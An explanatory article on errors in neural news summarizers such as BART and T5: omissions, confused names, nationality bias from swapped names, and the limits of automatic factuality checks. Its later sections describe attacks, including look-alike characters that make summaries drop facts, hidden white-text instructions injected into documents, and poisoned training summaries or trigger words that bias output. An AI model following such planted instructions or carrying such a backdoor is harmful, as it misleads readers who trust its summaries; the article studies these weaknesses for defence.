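Many of these problems occur when a summarizer joins passages that were apart in the article. For example, one article was about an Indian army expedition to remove trash from Mount Everest. A system that copies parts of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". The climbers had died trying to climb the mountain, but the summary reads as if they died collecting garbage.

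In 4.9% of the summaries, the sentences fit together but the selection gave a wrong impression. Zhang and colleagues counted such a summary only if both of its annotators considered it misleading. At least one annotator considered 149 summaries misleading, and both agreed on 79, so even careful readers often disagree about what a fair selection is.

A faithfulness check can't settle that disagreement, because it examines only what the summary contains. Two simple ratios show the difference:

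$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported statements in the summary}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important facts in the summary}}{\text{important facts in the document}}$$

The summary "Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started" contains one statement, which the text supports, so its support is 100%. But it leaves out the scientists' view that the vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, so a reader might expect one within months. If the important facts are the Ebola approval, the COVID-19 trials and the scientists' forecast, the summary's coverage is one third.

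Support is a form of precision, and coverage is a form of recall. Leaving out a true statement lowers coverage but can't make the remaining statements unsupported. Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts are important.

### When a wrong name outscores the right one

Wrong names and numbers are easier to test for. In *FRSUM*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured factual robustness, a model's ability to give the correct name or number a higher probability than wrong ones from the same document. The test leaves the document unchanged, although they call it an adversarial attack.

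The test takes a name or number $s$ from the reference summary and gives the decoder the document and the reference words that come before $s$. The rivals, $A_s$, are the other names and numbers in the document. The test then computes

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\;\max_{s^a \in A_s}\;\max\left(p(s^a_{1:t}) - p(s_{1:t}),\; 0\right)$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in $s$, $p(s_{1:t})$ is the probability of its first $t$ tokens, and $s^a$ is a rival. The attack succeeds if $d(s)$ is above zero, which happens whenever a rival is ahead at any step. The attack success rate is the share of names and numbers for which this happens, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

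Suppose the reference is "The strike ended after talks led by Anna Berg", and the document also mentions Paul Meyer. Each name has two tokens.

| Name | Probability of the first token | Probability of both tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 |
| Paul Meyer | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 |

The wrong name leads by 0.05 at the first step and trails at the second, so $d(s) = (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025$ and the attack succeeds, even though the full correct name is more likely than the full wrong one. A decoder that kept only the most likely token at each step would write "Paul", but beam search could keep both names and choose "Anna Berg". The success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of names a model would get wrong in its own summaries.

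The rule for choosing rivals also excludes only the exact correct name, so if a document contains both "European Union" and "EU", the test could count the shorter name as an error.

Wu and colleagues compared how often attacks on five models succeeded with the share of each model's summaries that human annotators found unfaithful. TransS2S is a transformer without pre-training, and in BERTSum only the encoder is pre-trained.

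| Model | XSum, attack success | XSum, unfaithful summaries | CNN/DailyMail, attack success | CNN/DailyMail, unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 53.1% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 40.1% | 83.7% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| BART | 26.7% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 60.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

When attacking T5, the method succeeded more often on numbers (43.4%) than on names (33.2%) on XSum, but less often on numbers (31.9%) than on names (40.2%) on CNN/DailyMail. BART showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest that XSum summaries often require a model to understand and restate a number, whereas on CNN/DailyMail it can copy one.

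Across the ten pairs of figures in the table, the correlation between attack success and the rate of unfaithful summaries was 0.57, or 0.60 when calculated from ranks. The rank correlation was much higher within each dataset, at 1.0 for XSum and 0.9 for CNN/DailyMail. Pooling the datasets lowers it because they differ in ways the test doesn't measure. For example, BART's attack success was about the same on both, but its XSum summaries were unfaithful more than twice as often.

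One likely reason is that many XSum errors come from outside the article. About a third of T5's errors on XSum did, compared with almost none on CNN/DailyMail. The rivals all come from the document, so the test can't detect a tendency to write "greece" or "gop" when neither word is in the input.

The high correlations within datasets are weak evidence too. Each is based on five models, and the human figures come from three different annotation studies. On XSum, ROUGE-L ranks the five models in the same order as the human judgments do, so factual robustness may partly reflect which models are better in general.

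### Training T5 to keep the right name ahead

FRSUM is also the name of a training method that Wu and colleagues built from the test. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}} + \frac{\eta}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\;\max_{s^a \in A_s}\;\max\left(\log p(s^a_{1:t}) - \log p(s_{1:t}) + \gamma,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}}$ is the usual loss on the reference summary, $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the margin $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the correct name must be. With an illustrative margin of 1, the penalty disappears only when the correct name is at least about 2.7 times as likely as its strongest rival at every step. In the strike example, the first step would add 1.15 to the penalty, and the second would add 0.75 even though "Anna Berg" is already ahead there.

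FRSUM makes the task harder by shifting the encoder states before it computes the penalty. If $h$ stands for these states and $\ell_s$ for the loss on the correct name, the shifted states are

$$\hat{h} = h + \tau\,\frac{\nabla_h \ell_s}{\lVert \nabla_h \ell_s \rVert}$$

The shift is in the direction that most quickly makes the correct name less likely. Its length, $\tau$, starts at zero and grows by 0.1 with each pass through the training data, up to 0.5. The model therefore has to rank the correct name above the alternatives even when its representation of the document is slightly damaged. A misspelling also shifts this representation, though probably in a less harmful direction.

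By its own measure, FRSUM helped T5 only a little. Attack success fell from 37.3% to 35.7% on XSum and from 37.5% to 36.4% on CNN/DailyMail. Two annotators found larger gains when they counted errors in 100 summaries from each dataset:

| Errors per 100 summaries | T5 | T5 with FRSUM |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, all errors | 103.5 | 92.5 |
| XSum, wrong names and circumstances | 51.5 | 41.0 |
| XSum, details from outside the article | 35.0 | 35.5 |
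| CNN/DailyMail, all errors | 30.0 | 17.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail, wrong names and circumstances | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, details from outside the article | 0.5 | 2.0 |

"Circumstances" are mainly numbers, times and places. Wu and colleagues report the reduction in these target errors on XSum as both 17.5% and 18.4%, but the counts in the table give 20.4%. On CNN/DailyMail, the reduction was 49.1%. Details from outside the article didn't decrease on either dataset, as one would expect, because the method takes all its rivals from the document.

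Errors on CNN/DailyMail fell by 42%, which is odd because attack success fell by only about one percentage point. The training may have corrected mistakes that the test doesn't detect, or the sample may have been too small for a precise estimate. Two older methods also reduced T5's errors on this dataset, to 20.0 and 22.5 per 100 summaries, so part of the gain isn't specific to FRSUM.

None of these tests altered the documents. They show that T5 can learn to confuse names less often in ordinary articles, but it is still unknown whether FRSUM also protects T5 against misspellings, synonyms or moved sentences.

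### Changing only a name

In a name-swap test, the document changes and the correct summary changes with it, but only in one place. If $x_{a \to b}$ is the document with the name $a$ replaced by $b$ throughout, an ideal summarizer $f$ would satisfy

$$f(x_{a \to b}) = f(x)_{a \to b}$$

Ideally, the new summary would match the old one except for the new name. In practice, researchers allow other differences in wording and look for a specific error, such as a changed nationality.

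Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, created a test of this kind from the opening paragraphs of more than nine thousand Wikipedia biographies. One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a sprinter from France who had won several French titles. The researchers changed only the name, to Naoki Tsukahara, so the paragraph still described a sprinter from France. In BART's summary, the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. BART had invented the birthplace and the parents, and it omitted the French titles.

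A BART model fine-tuned on XSum gave the person the nationality suggested by the new name in 27.10% of summaries when that name was Asian. The rate was 13.08% for European names, 3.66% for African names and 2.83% for American names. For PEGASUS, it was 4.57% for Asian names and below 2% for the others. PEGASUS copied passages of about eight tokens on average, compared with two for BART, so it had fewer opportunities to add content that wasn't in the source.

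The errors follow associations from pre-training. Ladhak and colleagues gave the pre-trained models the prompt "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked which country they ranked highest. BART ranked the expected country first for 71.2% of Asian names but only 14.33% of American ones. Across countries, stronger associations between names and nationality went with higher rates of wrong nationalities in summaries (rank correlation of about 0.8).

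Memorization of particular people can't fully explain BART's errors. The people in question all have Wikipedia pages, so BART might have memorized facts about them. But when Ladhak and colleagues inserted names from outside Wikipedia, the error rate was still 32% for Vietnamese names and 26% for Chinese names, compared with 2% for French names.

Name swaps can also show whether a summarizer treats groups differently. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) changed first names, titles and pronouns in 683 news articles to make the people in them male or female. Gender had almost no effect on whom BART included in its summaries, with the odds of appearing differing by only about 2% between men and women.

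A person's gender affected which unsupported claims BART added. In one pair, the summary of the female version called Melissa Levin the company's "first female executive", which the article didn't support. The summary of the male version made no similar claim. The BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. These cases are rare among 13,660 summaries, but the claims are plausible enough that few readers would check them.

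### AdvSumm and the footballer

*AdvSumm*, the 2025 study of training on shifted encoder vectors, gives the example of a footballer whose nationality BART infers from the name. BART describes "Ram Gupta" as Indian and "Minh Nguyen" as Vietnamese. The researchers fine-tuned BART-large and FLAN-T5-base on XSum, then tested them on 71,763 of Ladhak and colleagues' altered biographies.

Their remedy makes one change to each encoder vector $e$ during fine-tuning:

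$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

$L$ is the loss on the reference summary, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ every number in the vector moves up or down by 0.01. The model then trains to write the correct summary from $e'$. The method does not specifically target names or nationalities, but the researchers hoped that a model less sensitive to small changes in general would also react less to a changed name.

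The table shows the percentage of summaries with a wrong nationality, grouped by the origin of the inserted name.

| Model | American | Asian | African | European | Overall | ROUGE-1 on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 | 43.45 |
| BART, also trained on back-translated articles | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 40.02 |
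| FLAN-T5 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| FLAN-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 37.86 |

For BART, the method removed more than two thirds of the errors but lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.43 points. For FLAN-T5, it lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.13 points with almost no benefit, because the model rarely made the error without the method. The researchers attribute this to its training on many kinds of instructions. FLAN-T5 may also have copied more of the text, as PEGASUS did, but they don't report how much each model copied.

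BART's starting rate of 5.61% is less than half the 12.87% that Ladhak and colleagues measured for their version. Different fine-tuning probably explains much of the gap, so neither figure is a fixed property of BART.

A summary that mentions no nationality counts as correct in this test, so AdvSumm may have trained BART either to report the right nationality or to leave it out. The error rate doesn't distinguish between these, but the share of summaries with the correct nationality would.

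The training also doesn't stop a model from inventing other details. The same researchers used AdvSumm to reduce political slant in news summaries. In one example, a gunman at a Texas church killed two people before a security volunteer shot him. The summary added that the gunman had wounded three others, which the article didn't mention.

### How automatic checks work

People can find such errors by comparing each summary with its document, but this is slow. Several kinds of program are designed to find the errors automatically.

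Entailment checks, such as SummaC, use a model to estimate whether summary sentences follow from passages in the document. Question-answering checks, such as QuestEval, create questions from the summary, answer them from the document and compare the answers. For the sentence "The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019", a question might be "What did the FDA approve in 2019?", and the document's answer would be the Ebola vaccine. Newer checks, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, use models trained specifically to judge whether a source supports a claim. Researchers can also prompt a chat model to score the summary.

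For long documents, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, find the best support for each summary sentence and then average the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k} M(s_j, d_k)$$

$M$ is the check, $s_j$ is one of the $m$ sentences in the summary, and $d_k$ is a passage from the document. Suppose three sentences score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, with the last scoring low because it names the wrong person. The average is 0.63. Adding a sentence copied from the document, with a score of 1.0, would raise the average to 0.73 without correcting the name. A program that looks for false summaries should therefore report the lowest sentence score as well as the average.

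### How the checks do under testing

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that real checks have this weakness. For summaries that contained an error, they compared the effect of correcting it with the effect of adding an unrelated sentence from the document. For most checks, the added sentence raised the score too much, often by at least as much as the correction. QuestEval's scores didn't improve meaningfully even when a person had corrected the error.

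Phrases that added no facts also raised the scores of several checks. Developers who train or select a summarizer by such a score may therefore get summaries that score higher without being more accurate.

Ramprasad and Wallace also sorted summaries by difficulty. They trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap, and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. Every check did worse on these summaries. A summary with a wrong name from the same document is likely to be hard, because nearly all its words still match the source.

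GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was the most reliable check in these tests. It scored corrected summaries higher and mostly ignored harmless rewording, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the documents agreed with common knowledge, and in 3.1% when the researchers had rewritten the documents to contradict well-known facts. Name swaps create a similar conflict, so a judge that associates "Minh Nguyen" with Vietnam might accept BART's error.

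Mujahid and colleagues tested six checks on science fiction stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their facts, such as using synonyms, simplifying sentences or replacing a claim with an equivalent negation. No check gave stable scores throughout. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it handled negations poorly, especially in legal texts. UniEval, a check built on T5, handled them poorly in all three domains. A check that lowers a summary's score for replacing "approved" with "did not reject" is a poor guide to whether an attack has reversed a claim.

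Results from one task may not carry over to another. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) evaluated short texts about hotel highlights and found that chat models were unreliable at judging faithfulness. Entailment checks and simple word statistics agreed moderately with human judgments and were the best ready-made options. However, the crowdworker annotations used to test the chat models were noisy, which may have made the models look worse than they were.

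The check also has to process the altered document. MiniCheck has a version built on FLAN-T5, and BARTScore uses BART to estimate how likely a summary is. Look-alike letters that break up words for the summarizer may do the same for a check with the same tokenizer. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by comparing each summary with the clean document, provided that the change preserved the meaning, but a company that receives only the altered document can't make that comparison.

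### Errors that leave nothing to check

Omissions are the hardest problem for these programs. Zhang and colleagues compared five automatic scores with human judgments of extractive summaries. For summaries that misled through their selection of facts, no score had a correlation above 0.12. BERTScore did best, and FactCC, an entailment check, had a correlation of about zero.

Much newer chat models have the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them as judges of notes that summarize medical consultations. They removed, changed or added one fact in a correct note, then counted how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge setups, the judges did this 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

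One explanation, which Fox and colleagues take from earlier research, is that attention matches a query to keys, and a missing fact has no key. Rewording the instructions or taking votes among several judgments didn't make the judges useful for finding omissions in individual notes.

Checking worked better in the other direction, by first listing the facts in the conversation and then looking for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which used a single prompt, detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, particularly when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere in other words. In those cases the note still contains the information, but a doctor who looks for it in the usual place won't find it.

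Stricter instructions can cause the opposite problem. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a chat model used a checklist to judge summaries of conversations. A revision added three questions, including whether an omission, such as the condition attached to a decision, made the summary's other statements misleading. The share of consistent summaries that passed then fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. The other two questions may have caused part of this drop, but a judge told to look for missing context can easily find some in any short summary.

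*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions by changing the source. It replaces one fact in the document with a plausible alternative and measures how much the probability of the existing summary changes. With $D$ for the document, $D'$ for the altered version and $S$ for the summary, the idea can be written as

$$\Delta = \left|\log P(S \mid D) - \log P(S \mid D')\right|$$

Suppose the altered text makes a COVID-19 vaccine likely that year instead of unlikely. A summary that includes the scientists' forecast should become much less probable, while the probability of one that omits it should change less. The method needs a list of facts to test, and it works only if the model responds to the changed fact rather than to the new wording. With a model like BART, whose output can change when one word is replaced by a synonym, either the changed fact or the new wording could cause a large $\Delta$.

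## What an attacker could do to a summarizer in use

Automatic checks often miss omissions, but an omission misleads only readers who rely on the summary instead of the document. Whether an attacker could exploit such omissions depends on where the summarizer runs, who supplies its input, and what other software does to the text first.

### Services that have used BART

Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers from the Allen Institute for AI, displays one-sentence summaries called TLDRs ("too long; didn't read"). Price (2020) reported their launch on the site's search results pages in November 2020. In *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) report that BART writes them. The site covered about 205 million papers as of that account in January 2023, and the model may have changed since.

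Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *TLDR*, developed the method on computer science papers. They had only 1,992 papers with one-line summaries for training, so they also trained BART to write titles, which every paper has. A marker in the input determines whether the model writes a title or a summary. They considered two kinds of input: the abstract alone, which averaged 159 words, and the abstract, introduction and conclusion together, which averaged 993. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the longer input would often exceed BART's limit of 1,024 tokens, which would cut off the end of the conclusion. Kinney and colleagues don't specify which input the website uses.

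An attacker has little to gain from misleading a summarizer of scientific papers. Authors control the text of their own papers, but an author who wants an exaggerated summary can simply exaggerate in the abstract. Accidental damage is more likely, because extracting text from PDFs is prone to errors, as Kinney and colleagues warn. Unusual wording wouldn't reveal either problem, because summaries of the same paper already vary widely in wording. Cachola and colleagues compared one-line summaries by papers' authors with others based on reviewers' comments, and found that the two shared on average only 15% of their combined vocabulary.

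Brave Search was more exposed, because it summarized web pages, which anyone can write. In March 2023 Brave launched the Summarizer, which put a short answer above the search results. According to Brave, it combined models based on "either BART or DeBERTa" and heavily retrained on search data. One model looked for an answer in passages from web pages. Classifiers then screened the candidates for hate speech, vulgar language and spam, and another model rewrote the remaining text to remove repetition. Brave doesn't specify which model did what, but the rewriting model was probably BART, because DeBERTa has no decoder for generating text. The Summarizer answered about 17% of Brave's 22 million daily queries, or nearly four million.

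Brave replaced the Summarizer with a feature called Answer with AI in 2024, according to gHacks' *Brave Search*. Search Engine Land's *Brave Search unveils AI answer engine* reports that the feature runs mainly on Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. Both are decoder-only models.

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' software, offered Facebook's bart-large-cnn as a summarizer. It deprecated the model on May 30, 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

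All three cases involve BART. T5 is just as easy to download and run, but a company that uses either model internally has no reason to announce it, so we can't tell from public documents how common such use still is.

### A false story that fact-checkers don't see

Thota and Nilizadeh describe a scenario in which someone plants a fabricated story in several foreign news outlets and alters the text so that a fact-checking service's summaries leave the story out. The service therefore never examines it, and it continues to spread.

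The scenario is hypothetical. Thota and Nilizadeh say that Reuters and Google use summarization in fact-checking, but they don't show that either company uses BART or T5, or that a summary decides which stories get checked. For the claim about Google, they cite its documentation for ClaimReview, a format for labeling finished fact-checks.

The attacker would have to control the outlets or persuade them to publish the story. The alterations would have to survive editing and look normal to readers, because a story full of odd letters wouldn't spread well. The attacker wouldn't need access to the service's model, but would have to guess correctly that it relies heavily on opening sentences.

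The experiment also always put the altered text first among two or three documents, an advantage the attacker may not have in practice because a real service decides the order. If the false story came last, BART would probably leave out its opening anyway, as it usually did when the researchers moved a document to the end. And if the service combined ten articles of 700 words each, BART would reach its input limit soon after the first one, so a false story at the end could escape notice without any alteration.

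The service would presumably translate foreign stories before summarizing them. Translation programs normally produce ordinary letters, so most look-alike and invisible characters wouldn't reach the summarizer. They might still garble the translation, which could hide the story or draw attention to it. If a story needs no translation, cleaning the text can remove many of these characters. Cleaning can't undo synonyms or paraphrases, although synonyms had the least effect in the experiment.

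Publishing in several outlets gives the service more chances to notice the story. Suppose five outlets carry it, each version comes first in a separate group of articles, and BART summarizes each group. When Thota and Nilizadeh replaced single letters with look-alikes, BART left out the opening in 85.6% of cases. If the five results were independent, all five summaries would omit the story with probability $0.856^5$, or 46%, leaving a 54% chance that at least one would mention it. But the versions would resemble one another, so the results would be less independent and all five summaries would be more likely to omit the story. Unaltered copies on other sites, or a later sentence that repeats the claim, would give the fact-checkers a better chance of seeing it.

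The harm also depends on how fact-checkers find stories. Fact-checkers who rely only on summaries could miss the story entirely, but those who follow readers' tips or look at what is spreading on social media would probably still find it, perhaps after a delay.

### A page whose summary differs from its text

A website's owner can attack a summarizer more easily, because the owner controls all the text on a page and a tool that summarizes one page at a time has no other articles to draw on. Hidden characters suit such an attack because the page still looks normal. The owner could test them on a public model first, since changes that damaged BART's summaries also damaged those of the related DistilBART models.

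A page owner's motive for an attack is less obvious, because an owner who wants to spread a false claim can state it plainly on the page, and an accurate summarizer will repeat it. Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, said in a 2024 podcast that the company had checked a couple of complaints about false answers and found that "the web is wrong". Those answers came from Brave's newer system, not the one based on BART.

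The attack makes more sense for an owner who has to publish something true but wants few people to notice it. Boucher and colleagues mention that someone could alter the text of court disclosures and patents to make them harder to find. A company might similarly want to keep a fee in its terms of service out of a summary. A customer who read only the summary might then miss the fee, though a regulator who opened the page would see it.

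The attack fails if the program that extracts the page's text for summarizing deletes invisible characters and converts look-alikes to ordinary letters. Otherwise, BART receives the sentence about the fee as a string of unfamiliar pieces and may leave it out. The company can't be sure that it will, because hidden characters give little control over the new summary's content. They also stay on the page as evidence of tampering.

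The company could get the same result more simply by putting the fee near the end of a long document, past BART's input limit. No summary would mention it, and the document would contain nothing suspicious.

A customer with the page open can check the summary against it, but people who read an answer above search results may never open the sources. A page could influence Brave's Summarizer only if it appeared in the search results and the question-answering model then selected a passage from it. Altered text could fail at either stage. Brave linked to its sources but warned that the Summarizer could mix unrelated passages into a single result, which can happen without an attack.

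Boucher and colleagues describe a more dangerous scheme that targets search instead of the summary. An attacker creates several fake websites praising an unproven drug, then posts about the drug on social media. The sites and posts all write the drug's name with the same hidden characters. A victim copies the name from a post into a search engine, which returns the fake sites because no other pages contain that exact sequence of characters. The victim concludes that most of the internet supports the drug. The scheme fails if the victim types the name by hand.

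If the search engine also summarized its results, the summary would combine several fake pages that agree with one another. It could be faithful to all of them, and its links would lead back to the same sites, so a reader who checked the summary against its sources would find nothing wrong.

Such a scheme works only if the search engine indexes the pages, which can take a long time. Boucher and colleagues built a test site from altered copies of articles in Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English. They spent a year trying to get Google to index the whole site, and some pages never appeared.

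### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker can hide an instruction to the model in a document, such as a request to describe a product as safe. The attacker puts it where a program will read it but a person probably won't, such as in white text on a white page. A chat model receives the user's request and the document as one text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. If it does, the attacker can choose what the summary says. Changing spelling or moving words and sentences disrupts how a model processes the document, but gives the attacker much less control over the summary's content. Cleaning up unusual characters won't remove an instruction written in ordinary letters.

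Plain BART is not trained to follow instructions. Its only input is the document, and fine-tuning trains it to match the reference summary. It would most likely copy the instruction or leave it out, as it would any other sentence. If the instruction came at the top of the page, lead bias might put it in the summary, where the reader would see it.

Plain T5 responds to a limited kind of instruction. Hugging Face explains that each task has its own prefix, such as "summarize:" or "translate English to German:", in front of the input. The prefix is ordinary text, so a document that contains another task's prefix might mislead the model. But T5 learned only a fixed set of tasks this way. It might translate a passage instead of summarizing it, which a reader would notice immediately. An attacker could do even less with the marker in Semantic Scholar's model, which only selects between a title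 and a summary.

FLAN-T5 should be more vulnerable to hidden instructions, because its additional training taught it to follow instructions worded in many different ways. This is a prediction based on that training, as Thota and Nilizadeh did not test FLAN-T5 or hidden instructions.

Replacing BART with a model that follows instructions may therefore exchange one weakness for another. Brave's engineers explain that Answer with AI finds the paragraphs, sentences or table rows relevant to a query and gives them to a language model. That model probably handles misspellings better than BART did, since misspellings hardly affected the chatbots in Thota and Nilizadeh's tests. But an instruction inside a selected passage could influence the answer. Selecting short passages offers some protection, because an instruction unrelated to the query is less likely to be selected.

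### Altered training summaries

An attacker can also alter the examples that developers train the summarizer on. In a second experiment, Thota and Nilizadeh left the training documents unchanged but replaced some of the reference summaries with versions, written by GPT-3.5, that reversed their claims. In one summary, which said the unemployment rate had "dropped" to 8.2%, "dropped" became "increased" and the comment "Bad number" became "Good number".

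To decide which summaries to replace, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. In the standard form, the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The two gradients show how the loss on each example changes with the parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at their current values. A negative result means giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the loss on $z'$. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so Thota and Nilizadeh used a faster approximation called DataInf.

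They fine-tuned BART, T5 and PEGASUS on 2,000 examples from each dataset and replaced between 50 and 1,000 of the summaries. Replacing 5% had only slight effects, but replacing 30% changed all three models' behavior considerably. T5 was the most resistant.

They also selected examples with one model, then trained another on the altered data. The table shows how much of the second model's output reversed the source.

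| Dataset | Model used to select examples | Model trained on them | 10% altered | 20% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | BART | T5 | 23.48% | 80.42% | 88.53% | 93.52% |
| Multi-News | T5 | BART | 58.52% | 70.63% | 86.48% | 90.49% |
| Multi-XScience | BART | T5 | 8.72% | 58.47% | 76.53% | 86.48% |
| Multi-XScience | T5 | BART | 13.48% | 63.52% | 80.49% | 88.47% |

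Thota and Nilizadeh conclude that the attack transfers between models. This is less surprising than an altered document misleading a second model, because here the second model is also trained on the reversed summaries. It might learn to reverse claims regardless of which examples the attacker picked. Thota and Nilizadeh report no control with randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear whether choosing them with influence functions makes the attack more effective.

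It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. Thota and Nilizadeh label them as shares of summaries, but 23.48% of the 2,000 test summaries would be 469.6 summaries. They may be shares of sentences, because the program matches each summary sentence to one in the document and compares their sentiment. Sentiment is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true.

One published example comes from a model trained on Multi-News with 10% of the summaries altered. Before the change, its summary said that thieves had stolen rare books from a London warehouse. Afterward, the summary began "Thieves have not stolen", and it later quoted a dealer but said that the dealer "does not tell Sky News" those words. The new summary is almost entirely false, but so strange that most readers would notice.

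The altered data also made the models copy more from their sources. BART shifted toward copying when 7.5% of the training summaries were altered, and T5 and PEGASUS did so at 10%. Thota and Nilizadeh measured copying by comparing each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the document. Adding "not" to a copied sentence may barely lower that similarity, so some sentences counted as copied could reverse the source's claims.

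In another version of the attack, GPT-2 added abusive remarks to the training summaries. When at least 15% of the training summaries contained these remarks, the models' summaries had average toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Altering thirty percent of the 2,000 examples means changing 600, and the same share of Multi-News's full training set would be about 13,500. Thota and Nilizadeh assume that the attacker publishes a whole dataset that looks legitimate, which is more realistic than slipping thousands of false summaries into someone else's.

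Specialized summarizers may be easier targets because they often train on little data. Cachola and colleagues used 1,992 training papers, so falsifying the summaries of only about 200 would corrupt ten percent of the set. But researchers had summarized their own papers on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, so one attacker would have needed about 200 papers there. Semantic Scholar also trained its model on biomedical summaries and paper titles, which would dilute any false examples.

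Developers could find heavy tampering by comparing a few summaries with their documents. If 30% of summaries are reversed, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one reversed summary. If 5% are reversed, the chance is 40%. Adding "not" to a summary would hardly change its ROUGE score. Automatic consistency checks should be better at catching reversals than omissions, because a reversed claim contradicts the document.

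A narrower change would be harder to find. In work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, a chosen word in the input biases the tone of the summary. If that word were a company's name that appeared in one of every 5,000 documents, a developer who read 100 random summaries would have a 2% chance of seeing its effect. A summary can also favor the company through its choice of facts and adjectives without stating anything false, so readers would have much less reason to suspect it than a summary that says thieves "have not stolen" the books.
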